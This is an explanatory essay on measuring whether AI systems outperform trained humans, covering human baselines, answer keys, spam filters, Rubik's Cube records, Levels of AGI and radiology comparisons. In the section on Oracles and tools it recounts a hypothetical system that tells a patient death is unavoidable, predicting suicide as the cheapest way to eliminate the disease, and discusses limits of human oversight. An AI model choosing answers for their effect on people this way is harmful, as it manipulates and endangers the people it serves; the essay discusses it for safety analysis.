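# How to assess whether an AI system's outputs exceed what trained humans could produce

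## Oracles, tools, planners and human baselines

An AI system is superhuman at a task if it produces better outputs than people do. This definition leaves open which people to compare, how much training and time they get, and what counts as better. The question of whether a system is superhuman comes up whenever a company announces that its model beats doctors or programmers. It came up earlier in discussions of AI risk, where writers have asked whether people could safely take advice from a machine far more capable than themselves.

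*Tools versus agents* (2012), a LessWrong post by the Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong, discusses AI systems that recommend actions without carrying them out. One commenter complained that the debate ignored existing software and offered the spam filter as an example of a "strong super-human" AI. Another commenter agreed that the filter was much faster but said that if each side sorted ten million messages, "I'd do better". The doubter admitted that this assumed away tiredness and inattention, but said those seemed to be mostly a matter of speed. A reply argued that the filter was superhuman "exactly for those reasons", because people care about tiredness and inattention and the filter has neither. The reply also challenged the doubter to tell apart two lines of Japanese, one a pitch for unearned income and the other the name of a technology news site.

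The filter is far faster than human readers. Gmail's filters block nearly 10 million spam messages every minute, according to Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe*. If a careful reader takes 20 seconds a message, a pace that Mason (2004) used for a similar calculation in *The ‘humans are 99.84% accurate’ figure*, sorting 10 million messages would take about 55,600 hours, or some 28 years of full-time work. Keeping pace with Gmail by hand would require about 3.3 million people sorting at any given moment.

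*Better than Human* (Yerazunis, 2002) compared how well a spam filter and its creator, Bill Yerazunis, sorted email. The filter, CRM114, made three errors on 2,374 incoming messages, an accuracy of 99.87%. Yerazunis sorted 1,900 messages by hand, twice, and found three errors of his own, an accuracy of 99.84%. He declared the filter better than human, "or at least better than its creator". But at his own error rate he would have made 3.75 mistakes on the filter's 2,374 messages, so the claim rests on a difference of less than one message.

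People then came to treat the human figure as the accuracy of human beings in general. Mason pointed out that it described one man doing one task once. Sorting 1,900 messages at 20 seconds each would take ten and a half hours, so he was presumably either rushing or exhausted, and a fresh reader with one message and time to think should do better. A correspondent whom Mason quotes added that Yerazunis had seen the messages before and marked his own work, which would tend to inflate the figure. So nobody can tell from this test whether 99.84% is too low or too high for people in general. Nor does the test settle the argument under Armstrong's post, where one side had a rested reader in mind and the other a real person with a full inbox.

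### The baseline and the answer key

A **human baseline** is the measured performance of a stated group of people, used to judge the system's performance. In the same way, a school exam mark of 71 means little without knowing how the rest of the class did on the same paper in the same two hours.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, says "the same" should cover the instructions, any worked examples, the response format and access to outside tools. It proposes reporting the percentage of the human sample that the system outperforms. It discusses response speed separately from scores for cognitive ability, partly because speed depends on hardware and network connections. It still recommends measuring speed, since a system that fixes a coding bug in one minute is more useful than one that takes six hours. This scheme would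 have removed much of the disagreement between the two LessWrong commenters, because the filter would get separate figures for accuracy and speed, and the accuracy figure would come with a note of how long the people had worked.

The proposed sample is adults with at least an upper secondary education, chosen to represent the population. This suits the purpose of placing a system along the ordinary range of human ability, but it is a poor way to assess what *trained* people could do. For example, a reader who has never studied Japanese will fail on the Japanese lines for lack of schooling, which does not show that sorting Japanese spam is beyond human ability.

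**Ground truth** is the correct answer, established independently of the system and the people being compared. If a forecaster and an app disagree about whether it will rain tomorrow, tomorrow's rain gauge reading is the ground truth, because neither of them can influence it.

There is no independent measurement of whether an email is spam, so Yerazunis scored his filter against his own judgement. He acknowledged that his error rate put a margin of 0.16 percentage points on the filter's score. The gap between his accuracy and the filter's was only 0.03 points, so the comparison cannot show which was better.

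A larger test had the same problem. For a 2005 conference, researchers assembled a public collection of 92,189 messages, with the genuine ones drawn from the Enron investigation. They produced the answer key by running existing spam filters and having people judge the messages on which the filters disagreed. The key was therefore not fully independent of the filters, because an error they all shared would enter it unnoticed. The following year John Graham-Cumming put the messages on a website and invited the public to vote on them. Graham-Cumming (2006) reported in *SpamOrHam* that, when voting was about a fifth of the way to its target, the voters had agreed with the key on roughly 92% of the 81,013 messages they had seen. On 1,618 messages, several people had voted and their overall verdict contradicted the key.

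Some of those were mistakes in the key, which had, for example, labeled a note to an alumni mailing list as spam. In other cases the voters were wrong. Many accepted a fraudulent PayPal message as real, and several took genuine airline marketing for spam. Graham-Cumming estimated that people get about 98% right, below the 99.46% he had found in an earlier test of the public. He concluded that if one filter scores 99.2% and another 98.5%, nobody can tell which is better without knowing the margin of error in the test data.

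These voters didn't have to read thousands of messages, so they were closer to the unhurried reader than Yerazunis was, yet they still did worse. But they were judging strangers' mail, and someone who had ordered a ticket from that airline would have known why the email was sent. Although the 98% is a fair measure of the task they were given, it is a poor guide to how well people sort their own inboxes.

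Graham-Cumming quotes the trade's adage that one man's spam is another man's ham. Whether much marketing mail counts as spam depends only on whether the recipient wants it. The recipient's considered verdict is then the ground truth, and a filter can at best match it. But a filter can be more accurate than the same recipient late on a Friday, after four hundred messages. Both commenters therefore had a point, since the doubter was thinking of the considered verdict and the other commenter of the tired one.

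### Oracles, tools and planners

The 2012 post was mainly about systems that might one day advise people on medicine, engineering or politics, and the spam filter was a side issue. Three words from that discussion recur throughout writing on the subject.

An **Oracle** is an AI system whose only intended effect on the world is the answers it gives to questions. According to LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, the name comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The standard treatment, *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), is about a superintelligent machine, but the definition used here doesn't require superintelligence. For example, a chat assistant with no access to email, files or the web is a modest Oracle when someone asks it whether two medicines are safe together.

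A **tool** reports the result of a calculation and leaves people to decide and act. Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell distinguished tools from agents in a 2012 dispute over which AI designs would be safe. In his scheme, which Armstrong quotes, both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the data. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool summarises the calculation for the user, including the likely consequences and the alternatives. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores several routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ignore it or change the settings.

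A **planner** searches for a sequence of actions that brings about a stated result. Software that works out the order of a delivery van's stops is a planner. The route finder is also a planner, because of how it gets its answer. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky (2012) said he would build a route finder around a standard search method called A* (pronounced "A star"). The method treats the map as a network of junctions joined by stretches of road, each with a length. For each junction *n* it reaches, it adds the length so far, *g(n)*, to an estimate of the length remaining, *h(n)*, and it always extends the route with the lowest total. If the estimate never exceeds the true remaining length, the finished route is the shortest possible. When this is too slow, the programmer can multiply *h(n)* by a weight greater than one. The search then usually finishes sooner, and the route is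 at most that many times as long as the shortest one.

A navigation app can therefore be called an oracle because it answers a question, a tool because it leaves the driving to the driver, and a planner because it searches for a plan. We can't judge how good a system's output is from the label "tool", which only specifies who acts on that output.

### Why the limit of human ability seemed to matter

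People who worried about Oracles had reason to ask whether an answer lay beyond what humans could produce, because in their view human oversight ended at that point. If a trained person could have produced the answer, a trained person can go over the steps, spot a mistake and argue back, but otherwise the user may have little to rely on except the system's own account. Yudkowsky gave the example of an Oracle that reports that a certain DNA sequence will yield a protein that cures cancer. Even if the user asks why, no human can work out independently whether the protein will fold as the Oracle predicts. After a dozen such answers, he wrote, the user is taking them "on faith". Armstrong had the same worry about plans, where people would depend on the system's summary to know what they were agreeing to.

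That claim needs to be tested, and there are reasons to doubt it in both directions. It combines three questions that can have different answers for the same output.

Within their limits, a baseline and a ground truth can show whether an AI system's output is better than people's. The result applies only to the people and conditions tested. CRM114's three errors, for example, are evidence about how one filter compares with one tired programmer.

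Checking an output can be far easier than producing it. Yudkowsky mentions the Rubik's Cube. Researchers needed decades and a computer cluster to arrive at a program that solves any position in at most 20 moves, and he thought the unaided brain could not do this. Yet anyone with a cube can check a 20-move solution by making the moves, although checking whether a shorter one exists is much harder. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* credits Bostrom with the general point that answers to some classes of problem are easy to verify. Even the protein can be checked, because a laboratory can make it and test the result, though this is slow and expensive and doesn't explain the result.

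People also fail to check outputs that they are able to check. Any literate adult can sort an email, yet many still accepted the fake PayPal message. At ten million messages a minute, nobody checks more than a small fraction of the verdicts, though a person could easily judge any one of them. Branwen adds that the more people use and trust such a system, the less they check its answers before acting on them.

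**Was it chosen for its effect on people?** For a simple Bayesian spam filter, the kind the first commenter had in mind, the answer is no. The filter counts how often each word has appeared in past spam and in past genuine mail. For a new message, it starts with the overall odds of spam and multiplies them by P(word | spam) / P(word | genuine) for each word. If "unearned" appears in 2% of spam and 0.1% of genuine mail, that word multiplies the odds by 20. If the final odds pass a threshold, the message goes to the spam folder. The recipient's earlier complaints may have shaped the counts, but the calculation doesn't include how the recipient will respond to this classification.

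Adding such a term changes the character of the system. One commenter under Armstrong's post drew the dividing line at whether the quantity the system maximises depends on how people respond to seeing the plan. If it does, the consequences of *presenting* the plan start to count in its favour. Yudkowsky passes on an example from another commenter, in which a patient asks how to get rid of a disease as cheaply as possible. The system answers that death is near and unavoidable, and that the report is 99.999% reliable. It has predicted that the patient will commit suicide after reading this, which would eliminate the disease at no cost.

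Anyone could have written that answer, and a second doctor might well have caught it. Even a careful comparison of the system's outputs with people's would show nothing unusual. To learn why the system picked that answer over the others, one would have to look at how it scored them.

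## What it means to exceed what trained humans could produce

Yudkowsky's remark that an unaided human brain can't find a 20-move solution to the Rubik's Cube is a good test case for the word "superhuman", because the score is a count of moves and thousands of people have competed under written rules. Their results depend heavily on which rules they compete under.

In speed events, people try to solve a 3x3x3 puzzle cube as quickly as possible. Xuanyi Geng averaged 3.84 seconds in January 2026, according to Guinness World Records' *Fastest average time to solve a 3x3x3 rotating puzzle cube*. Fast solvers take about 50 moves, according to Bell's University of California article on a solving program from UC Irvine.

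In the fewest-moves event, competitors have an hour to solve a 3x3x3 cube and are scored only on the number of moves in their solution. The World Cube Association's *WCA Regulations* (2025) allow them paper, pens, stickers and up to three cubes, but forbid consulting anyone or using electronic aids other than an approved watch. Guinness World Records' *Fewest average moves to complete a 3x3x3 rotating puzzle cube* reports that Wong Chong Wen of Singapore set the record average of 19.33 in March 2026, with solutions of 18, 19 and 21 moves.

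There is also an unofficial event with much tighter limits. Under the rules on Cubing Contests, competitors have two minutes and turn the cube directly instead of writing a solution down, and their first solution is final. The best average listed there is 36.00, from October 2025.

| Conditions | Moves |
|---|---|
| Speed solve, finished in seconds | about 50, typical of fast solvers |
| Two minutes, nothing written, first solution final | 36.00, best average |
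| One hour, paper, three cubes | 19.33, best average |

Suppose a program averages 30 moves. The same program would easily beat the speed solvers, beat the two-minute record by six moves, and lose to Wong by more than ten.

### A definition with the conditions written in

Whether a system exceeds people depends on a stated comparison group and the conditions *c* they work under: their training, the information they receive, and the time, aids and number of attempts they have. Let *s* be the system's score, with higher scores better, and let *Q(q, c)* be the score that a fraction *q* of the group does not surpass under those conditions. The system exceeds people at *c*, at level *q*, if *s > Q(q, c)*. With *q* = 0.5 the system beats the median person, and with *q* = 1 it beats everyone in the group. For the cube, the score can be the negative of the number of moves.

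The score *s* is normally an average, so it depends on the mix of problems. A test made of easy mazes, for example, will give a poor maze solver a high average. In *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, Burden (2024) prefers to measure the largest maze a system reliably solves, because that figure shouldn't change with the proportion of easy mazes. He also asks how to judge a chess program that beats the world champion but loses to an amateur. A single *s* would hide that inconsistency, so a claim that a system exceeds people should include results broken down by difficulty, and the system and the people should face the same problems.

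It is hard to decide which aids to allow when comparing an AI system with people. Burnell and colleagues would give both sides the same tools. They point out that if a system can search the internet, a test of historical memory becomes a test of searching. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in the Google DeepMind paper "Levels of AGI", consider a different rule for some tasks. To judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, they would compare it with a person driving a car that has modern safety technology, since that is the realistic alternative.

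Both rules are defensible, but they can lead to very different baselines. A computer can find the shortest solution to a scrambled Rubik's Cube in seconds. If competitors in fewest-moves events could use laptops, they would all submit that solution, and no AI system could beat them. A baseline that allows generous aids may therefore measure the aids instead of human skill.

A comparison between people and a program should also account for the information people receive. Fewest-moves competitors see the sequence of turns that scrambled the cube, so they could solve it just by reversing that sequence. The World Cube Association therefore disqualifies solutions derived from the scramble, and an official may ask a competitor to explain the purpose of each move. A fair comparison would hold the program to the same restriction or show it only the scrambled cube.

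The number of attempts can change who counts as the best human. *Jacob Sherwen Brown ties Fewest Moves World Record single* reports that Brown had never achieved a result below 29 moves when he found a 16-move solution at a British championship. His other two results in that round were 31 and 33. The 16-move solution tied the world record for a single result, but his average of 26.67 was more than seven moves worse than Wong's current average. If a company runs its model a thousand times and reports the best answer, the human figure should also be one person's best of a thousand attempts.

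### Which people

What "human level" means depends on which people the AI is compared with. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* argues that there is no such level, because people differ so much in ability at any given kind of mental work. Proposals for measuring AI progress use different comparison groups. Burnell and colleagues chose adults with secondary education, while *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses "a well-educated adult". Morris and colleagues count only adults who have the relevant skill, so for a test of English writing they would exclude people who aren't literate and fluent in English.

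Most people who left school with a certificate would probably fail to solve a cube in an hour, so any program that finishes would beat the median of that group. Competitors are much harder to beat. In late 2024, a best result of 19 moves ranked 25th in the world and 22 moves ranked 154th, according to the entry list for the World Cube Association's *Singapore Championship 2025*. A best of 32 moves ranked 2,271st in June 2026, and a best of 49 ranked 7,477th in July 2024, according to the association's profiles *Jihu Mun (문지후)* and *Nicholas Wong Cheng Kan*, respectively.

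At least 7,477 people have an official result. A best result of 19 is in the top 0.4% of them, 22 in the top 2.1%, and 32 in the top 31%. These shares are upper limits, since the full list is longer. They are based on each person's best result, often from many attempts, so a program's average shouldn't be ranked against them.

Competitors must work alone, so the records can't show what a team would do, but we can estimate it roughly. Wong's record round and two other rounds of his listed by the World Cube Association give nine solutions: 18, 19, 21, 23, 21, 21, 19, 21 and 20 moves. Four of the nine are 20 moves or fewer. If three solvers of his standard worked separately on the same cube and submitted the shortest answer, the chance that it had 20 moves or fewer would be 1 − (5/9)³, or about 83%. That assumes their successes are independent, which is optimistic because they would all struggle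 with a hard position. Such a team could be found, since Wong shared first place with two others at the World Cube Association's *FMC World 2026*, all with an average of 20.00.

The output of larger groups is harder to estimate. One commenter on *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group post about a chapter of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), claimed that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. He thought the scientific community couldn't absorb most of what it produced. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. On either account, we can't estimate the output of a thousand researchers by multiplying one researcher's output by a thousand.

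"All of humanity" is the least useful comparison unless the assessor specifies which tools people may use. For example, people wrote the programs that solve the Rubik's Cube. If those programs' solutions count as human output, so do the outputs of the AI system being tested, because people built that too, and the system can't exceed a group that includes it.

### Three meanings of "could"

The clearest evidence that people could do something is that somebody has done it. Guinness World Records reports that Sebastiano Tronto found a 16-move solution to a Rubik's Cube in June 2019, so a 16-move solution is within human ability. The absence of an example is much weaker evidence that people couldn't do something. Tronto also set the record average that weekend, at 22.00 moves. Anyone who concluded from that record that an average of 20 was superhuman would have been wrong within five years, because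 by June 2024 the record average on the World Cube Association list was Wong's 20.00. The record fell to 19.67 in March 2025 and to 19.33 a year later.

"Could" may also mean that people would produce the output if they had the training and time. This is the sense that matters for *trained* humans, and it is hard to test because it concerns people who haven't yet had the training. One can train a group and test them, or look at how fast people have been improving. Krakauer, Kardeş and Grochow (2025), in *Universality in Collective Intelligence on the Rubik's Cube*, fitted curves to about two decades of competition records and found that exponential curves described the improvement well. They attribute the improvement to the gradual spread of memorised sequences of turns that shorten the path to a solution.

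A trend like that is a reason to doubt that today's record marks the human limit. But most scrambled cubes need 18 moves to solve, so the record average can fall by little more than one move, however much anyone trains.

In the loosest sense, people could do anything a computer can do, because a person with enough paper could carry out the program's steps by hand. No computer output would then count as superhuman, and the word would no longer be useful. This sense ignores how long the work would take. A Rubik's Cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions, and someone who wrote down one per second would need about 1.4 trillion years to list them, although clever methods avoid listing them all. The definition above avoids the problem by including the time limit in *c*.

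### What "Levels of AGI" specifies

Morris and colleagues proposed their scheme to make discussion of artificial general intelligence (AGI) more precise. AGI roughly means a system at least as capable as a person at most tasks. The scheme has separate ratings for performance and generality. A narrow system does a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Level 0, which sits below the five performance levels, is for things like calculators that involve no AI.

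| Level | Performance | Narrow examples from the paper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based systems |
| 2 Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa |
| 3 Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly |
| 4 Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
| 5 Superhuman | better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish |

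The levels are values of *q*, so they fit easily into the definition, but much of *c* is missing. Morris and colleagues give no general rule for how long people get, and they leave open whether people may use tools, which tasks a general system must do, and what proportion of them. They suspect the proportion will be very high but below 100%, since individual people are generally intelligent without being good at everything.

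The definition of "skilled" can change a result by several levels. Among fewest-moves competitors, a best result of 32 moves is at least Competent, but the rankings above can't show whether it is Expert. If the skilled group is everyone who can solve a cube, a 32-move solution is probably shorter than almost all of theirs, because even fast solvers take about 50 moves.

The top level is also hard to assess because it requires comparing the system with the best performer alive. Burnell and colleagues considered testing whether a system matches the best person in their sample, but noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify. Their main proposal uses the 99th percentile instead. Even then, they would want more checks before concluding anything, since no practical sample covers the full range of human ability. Human records also change. Even for the cube, which is unusually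 well documented, the record average fell by almost three moves between 2019 and 2026.

Morris and colleagues give AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence, as an example of a superhuman narrow system. They place it above the world's top scientists at that task, but the comparison is with scientists who also have to predict the structure. A scientist with a laboratory can determine many structures by experiment, so the verdict depends on excluding laboratory access from *c*.

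### Faster, more, broader or better

*Superintelligence 5* compares intelligence to baking. A better baker might bake a cake faster, bake more cakes, or bake better cakes. AI systems can beat people in any of these ways, and can also do the work more cheaply. Each is a valid basis for comparison, but beating people in one way doesn't imply beating them in another. For example, Gmail's spam filter sorts more email than any person could, but that doesn't show it is more accurate.

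Speed and quality are easy to confuse when there is a deadline. A mind that ran ten times faster could do ten hours of thinking in the hour allowed for fewest-moves solving, and would presumably find shorter solutions. One way to separate the two is to keep giving people more time. If they catch up, the system's advantage was speed. If their results level off below the system's, it has an advantage in quality under those conditions. The imaginary 30-move program has no such advantage, because people beat it once they have an hour and some paper.

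Breadth can also make a system seem more exceptional than it is. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and attention, and describe a hypothetical system that is above the human median on all ten. They say it can match "at least 50% of the human sample", which is true of each faculty separately. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the real share would be larger, but it must be below half unless the same people are above the median on every faculty. A system can therefore have a rare combination of abilities without being exceptional at any of them. A team with one specialist for each faculty would easily outperform such a system.

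Bostrom similarly divides superintelligence into three kinds. *Speed superintelligence*, an entry by Pablo on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the first as a system that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. *Collective superintelligence*, by Leo and Pablo, describes the second as many smaller intellects whose combined performance vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains. *Quality superintelligence*, by Pablo and Leo, describes the third as at least as fast as a typical human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent".

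None of these definitions quantifies "much" or "vastly", and they use different comparison groups. The first compares the system with a typical mind, and the second with any existing cognitive system, which could include a company or a whole scientific field. The third comes closest to addressing what humans could produce, because Bostrom means tasks that people can't do in practice. But "in practice" doesn't specify how long people have, how they were trained or what they may use.

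Bostrom argues that each of the three kinds could eventually produce the others, so their "indirect reach" is the same even though they are good at different tasks at first. *Superintelligence 5* illustrates the difference with the task of finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, whereas ten ordinary people searching at once would be only a bit faster than one. *Superintelligence 5* adds that it isn't obvious what multiplying the *quality* of intelligence by ten would mean.

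### Twenty moves

The number in Yudkowsky's remark is a worst case. A position's distance is the length of its shortest solution, counting a half-turn as one move. Krakauer and colleagues explain that 20 is the largest distance of any position. Most positions have a distance of only 18, so a 20-move solution to one of them matches the maximum but is two moves longer than necessary.

The record of 16 needs a similar correction, because only some scrambles have a 16-move solution. There are 18 possible first moves, since each of the six faces can turn in three ways. Each later move has at most 15 useful options, because turning the same face twice in a row is wasteful. This gives about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ sequences of 16 moves or fewer, which can solve at most a fifth of the 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions. The real share is smaller because many sequences solve the same position. A better score would be the number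 of moves above the shortest solution for that scramble.

DeepCubeA, the Irvine program, does well by that standard. Bell reports that it solved every test position, taking a fraction of a second, and found a shortest solution about 60% of the time. Five of Wong's nine solutions had more than 20 moves, so they can't have been the shortest. At most four (44%) were, and probably far fewer. This is a small sample on different scrambles, but together with the difference in speed it is good evidence that DeepCubeA exceeds even the record holder. Pierre Baldi, the senior researcher, also said that the program takes "about 20 moves", but that figure shouldn't be compared with Wong's 19.33 because Bell doesn't give the rule for counting half-turns.

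Yudkowsky's claim was about what a brain can do with "the native human planning algorithm". If that means a person with no learned methods and no paper to write on, he is very likely right. Krakauer and colleagues point out that someone who can see only a move or two ahead can hardly tell whether the cube is closer to being solved. They model solving as a random walk in which each move goes one step towards the solution with probability *p* and otherwise one step away. Starting *r* moves from the solution, a solve takes about *r*/(2*p* − 1) moves on average.

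For a typical distance of 18, a 50-move speed solve corresponds to *p* = 0.68, the two-minute record of 36 moves to *p* = 0.75, and Wong's record to *p* = 0.97. Without any method, *p* is below one half at most positions, and the walk tends to drift away from the solution. The model is crude because real solvers use memorised sequences instead of choosing each turn separately, but it shows how much of the performance comes from learning. Fast solvers who use the most popular method in full know roughly a hundred such sequences, most of which other people worked out.

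The claim is false if it covers people with learned methods, paper and an hour. Krakauer and colleagues date the first official solutions as short as 20 moves to around 2015. Their curve uses yearly averages of records, so the first individual case may have been earlier, but Tronto's 16-move solution shows that people had reached that level by 2019 at the latest. There is little evidence about people with learned methods and no paper. The best single result in the two-minute event is 33 moves, but those competitors have very little time and can't undo a mistake, so their results don't show what an expert with a trained memory would manage in an hour.

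Yudkowsky may also have meant a method that solves *every* position in 20 moves or fewer, as the researchers and their computers did. Wong's results of 21 and 23 moves show that even the record holder, with paper and three cubes, can't yet do that reliably.

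## Choosing and measuring the human comparison group

Few tasks have a record of human performance like the thousands of official results for solving the Rubik's Cube. To compare an AI system with people at reading X-rays or answering questions about a text, a researcher usually has to find people, test them, and decide how to turn their answers into a score. These choices can change the human score by more than the difference between the human and AI scores.

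Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, drew on measurement theory and earlier work on AI evaluation to recommend how to design, run and report a human baseline. They condensed the recommendations into a checklist and used it to review 115 human baselines from evaluations of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to measure differences between people and AI reliably.

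*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) critiques language tests on which AI systems had overtaken the human score. On SuperGLUE, a set of ten English tasks, the human baseline ranked eighth on the leaderboard, and the best systems beat it on six. Models have improved a great deal since then, but most of the faults it found were in how researchers had tested the people, and better models don't fix those.

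### Assembling the group

A claim about what trained people can do should be tested against people with the relevant training. Most of the human scores in SuperGLUE came from crowdworkers, who do small online jobs for pay. Using crowdworkers is reasonable for questions about a short passage, but less reasonable for the Word in Context task, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The annotators scored 80% on that task, but they weren't dictionary editors, who make that judgement for a living.

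Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, recruited more selectively for FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In 2025 it held a contest at MIT for about forty people, in eight teams of four or five. Participants had to show exceptional ability, for example through a PhD or a strong undergraduate competition record. Each team had at least one subject expert, but none had experts in all four advanced fields in the contest. Most participants were also local, and Boston has few specialists in analysis.

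Next, a qualifying test removes people who have misunderstood the task or aren't trying, but it also changes who the group represents. For six of the SuperGLUE tasks, workers did practice questions, and only those who scored at or above the median went on to the real test. The published "human" scores for those tasks therefore reflect the better half of the workers who tried. This is a legitimate comparison group, provided the selection is disclosed in the report and the screening happens before anyone sees the test answers.

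Pay affects effort. Declerck and colleagues found rates from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour, and no declared rate for one reading task. On that task, people got 18.2% wrong, and the best system beat them by 7.8 points. They suspect that low pay explains part of such gaps, though they didn't test this by paying some workers more. Epoch AI offered prizes of $1,000, $800 and $400 to the top three teams in a four-and-a-half-hour contest, and $150 (about $33 an hour) to each of the other participants. Prizes also reward correct answers, unlike a fixed fee per question, which rewards finishing quickly.

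People in the comparison group need instructions on what counts as correct, because a system trained on thousands of marked examples has already learned this. Giving people comparable practice is a larger problem. The Word in Context annotators had no definitions to show them how finely to divide meanings. To see how much this mattered, Declerck and colleagues asked 25 people at a language technology conference in Copenhagen to answer six of the test's items. On three of the six, the majority disagreed with the official answer. For example, according to the answer key, "fall" has the same meaning in "fall asleep" and "she fell to pieces", but 17 people said it doesn't. The paper also lists those three items as doubtful, so they don't give an error rate for the whole test. But they show that a competent reader can lose marks by disagreeing with a questionable key.

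Some answer keys were wrong. One science question asked what affects an object's motion, and its key accepted "Mass of the object" but rejected "The object's mass". A system may learn such quirks from the training examples, but they only confuse people. Declerck and colleagues cite a study by Nangia and Bowman in which keeping only the questions on which five annotators all agreed moved the comparison in people's favour by more than three points on average.

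The people and the system should also answer the same questions. On seven of the ten SuperGLUE tasks, people answered only a sample of the test questions. On BoolQ, a yes-or-no task, they answered 100 of the 3,245 questions and scored 89.0%, while the best of the five leading systems scored 92.4%. With only 100 questions, the margin of error on the human score is about six points, which is larger than the 3.4-point gap.

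The last choice is how to combine the answers. Most SuperGLUE tasks used a majority vote, while Word in Context averaged the annotators' individual scores. If five people are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, their average score is 80%, but their majority vote is right 94% of the time. The vote helps less when they all get the same ambiguous question wrong. Either figure can be a fair baseline, depending on whether the AI is being compared with a small group or with a typical member of it.

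Readers can only judge these choices if the researchers publish them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological knowledge, asks reports to state the number of participants, their qualifications and scores, how they were recruited, what resources they had and any differences between their test and the AI's. If there is no human baseline, it asks developers to explain why and give another reference point, such as expert judgement. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three developers' reports from spring 2025 against the standard. All three included some of the recommended details, but many appeared inconsistently and a few were missing from all three.

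### How many people

Suppose a system beats everyone in the comparison group. Some people outside the group might still beat it, and a short calculation limits how many. If a share *p* of all such people would beat the system, the chance that none of *n* randomly chosen people does is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With four people, the bound is 53%, so a system that beats all four could still be worse than half the profession. If one person in the group beats the system, the bound comes from the chance of seeing at most one such person, which is (1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the last column below.

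| People tested | Upper bound if none beats the system | Upper bound if one does |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 75% |
| 12 | 22% | 34% |
| 59 | 5% | 8% |
| 299 | 1% | 1.6% |

In the scheme by Morris and colleagues, an "Exceptional" system matches at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults. To support that claim by random sampling, a company would have to test 299 skilled adults, and its system would have to beat every one of them.

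Medical studies usually compare AI models with small groups of clinicians. *Externally validated and clinically useful machine learning algorithms*, a review of cancer studies, found an average of 12 clinicians per model, ranging from 1 to 109. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, a review of 20 imaging studies, includes one comparison with ten radiologists and one with three. Groups of these sizes may be enough to estimate how an average clinician performs, but researchers can learn little from them about the best clinicians.

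The formula also assumes random selection, but researchers usually recruit whoever is nearby and willing. Four colleagues at one hospital may have learned from the same teachers, so they provide less information than four strangers would. If the claim is about the very best people, looking for them directly takes less effort. One fewest-moves champion is better evidence about the limits of human cube solving than 299 randomly chosen competitors.

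### CheXNet and its four radiologists

CheXNet is a neural network that estimates the probability of pneumonia from a chest X-ray. Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) claimed in *CheXNet* that the network performed "at a level exceeding practicing radiologists". They compared it on 420 images with four radiologists at Stanford University, who had 4, 7, 25 and 28 years of experience.

The comparison between CheXNet and four radiologists used the F1 score, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). Precision (*P*) is the share of flagged images that really show pneumonia, and recall (*R*) is the share of pneumonia cases flagged. CheXNet scored 0.435. The radiologists scored 0.442, 0.383, 0.365 and 0.356, an average of 0.387.

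One of the four radiologists did better than CheXNet. The share of all radiologists who would do better could be as high as 75%, according to the table, or as low as about 1.3%, by the same reasoning in the other direction. Even the order of the top two is uncertain, because the difference between their scores (0.442 and 0.435) is much smaller than the margins of error.

Rajpurkar and colleagues nonetheless reported a statistically significant advantage over the average radiologist. They randomly resampled the images 10,000 times and recalculated the difference each time, which gave a 95% interval from 0.005 to 0.084. This interval shows how the result might change with other X-rays, but not with other radiologists, because every resample used the same four.

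Oakden-Rayner and Palmer (2020), in *Docs are ROCs*, reanalysed the results with a method that allows for both. They used the area under the curve, which is the chance of ranking a random pneumonia case above a random healthy one. The radiologists' area was 0.73, with an interval from 0.66 to 0.83. CheXNet's was 0.77, well within that interval. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer called the evidence for a meaningful difference "not compelling".

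They also objected to the common practice of averaging doctors' results on sick and healthy patients separately, because it can understate the doctors' skill. For example, two equally skilled doctors may differ in how readily they flag an image. One flags at the slightest suspicion, catching 95% of the sick patients but clearing only 60% of the healthy ones. The other needs stronger evidence, and catches 60% and clears 95%. Their averages are 77.5% on both measures. But under the usual bell-curve model of such judgements, an equally skilled doctor who took a middle course would get about 83% on both.

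For CheXNet this made little difference, but in a skin cancer study it may have reversed the result. The average of 22 dermatologists fell below the AI system's curve, but Oakden-Rayner and Palmer noticed that only four of the 22 were worse than this supposed average. When they fitted a curve to the dermatologists' scores, the area under it was 0.97, compared with 0.94 for the system. They had read the scores off a published graph by eye, so small errors are likely.

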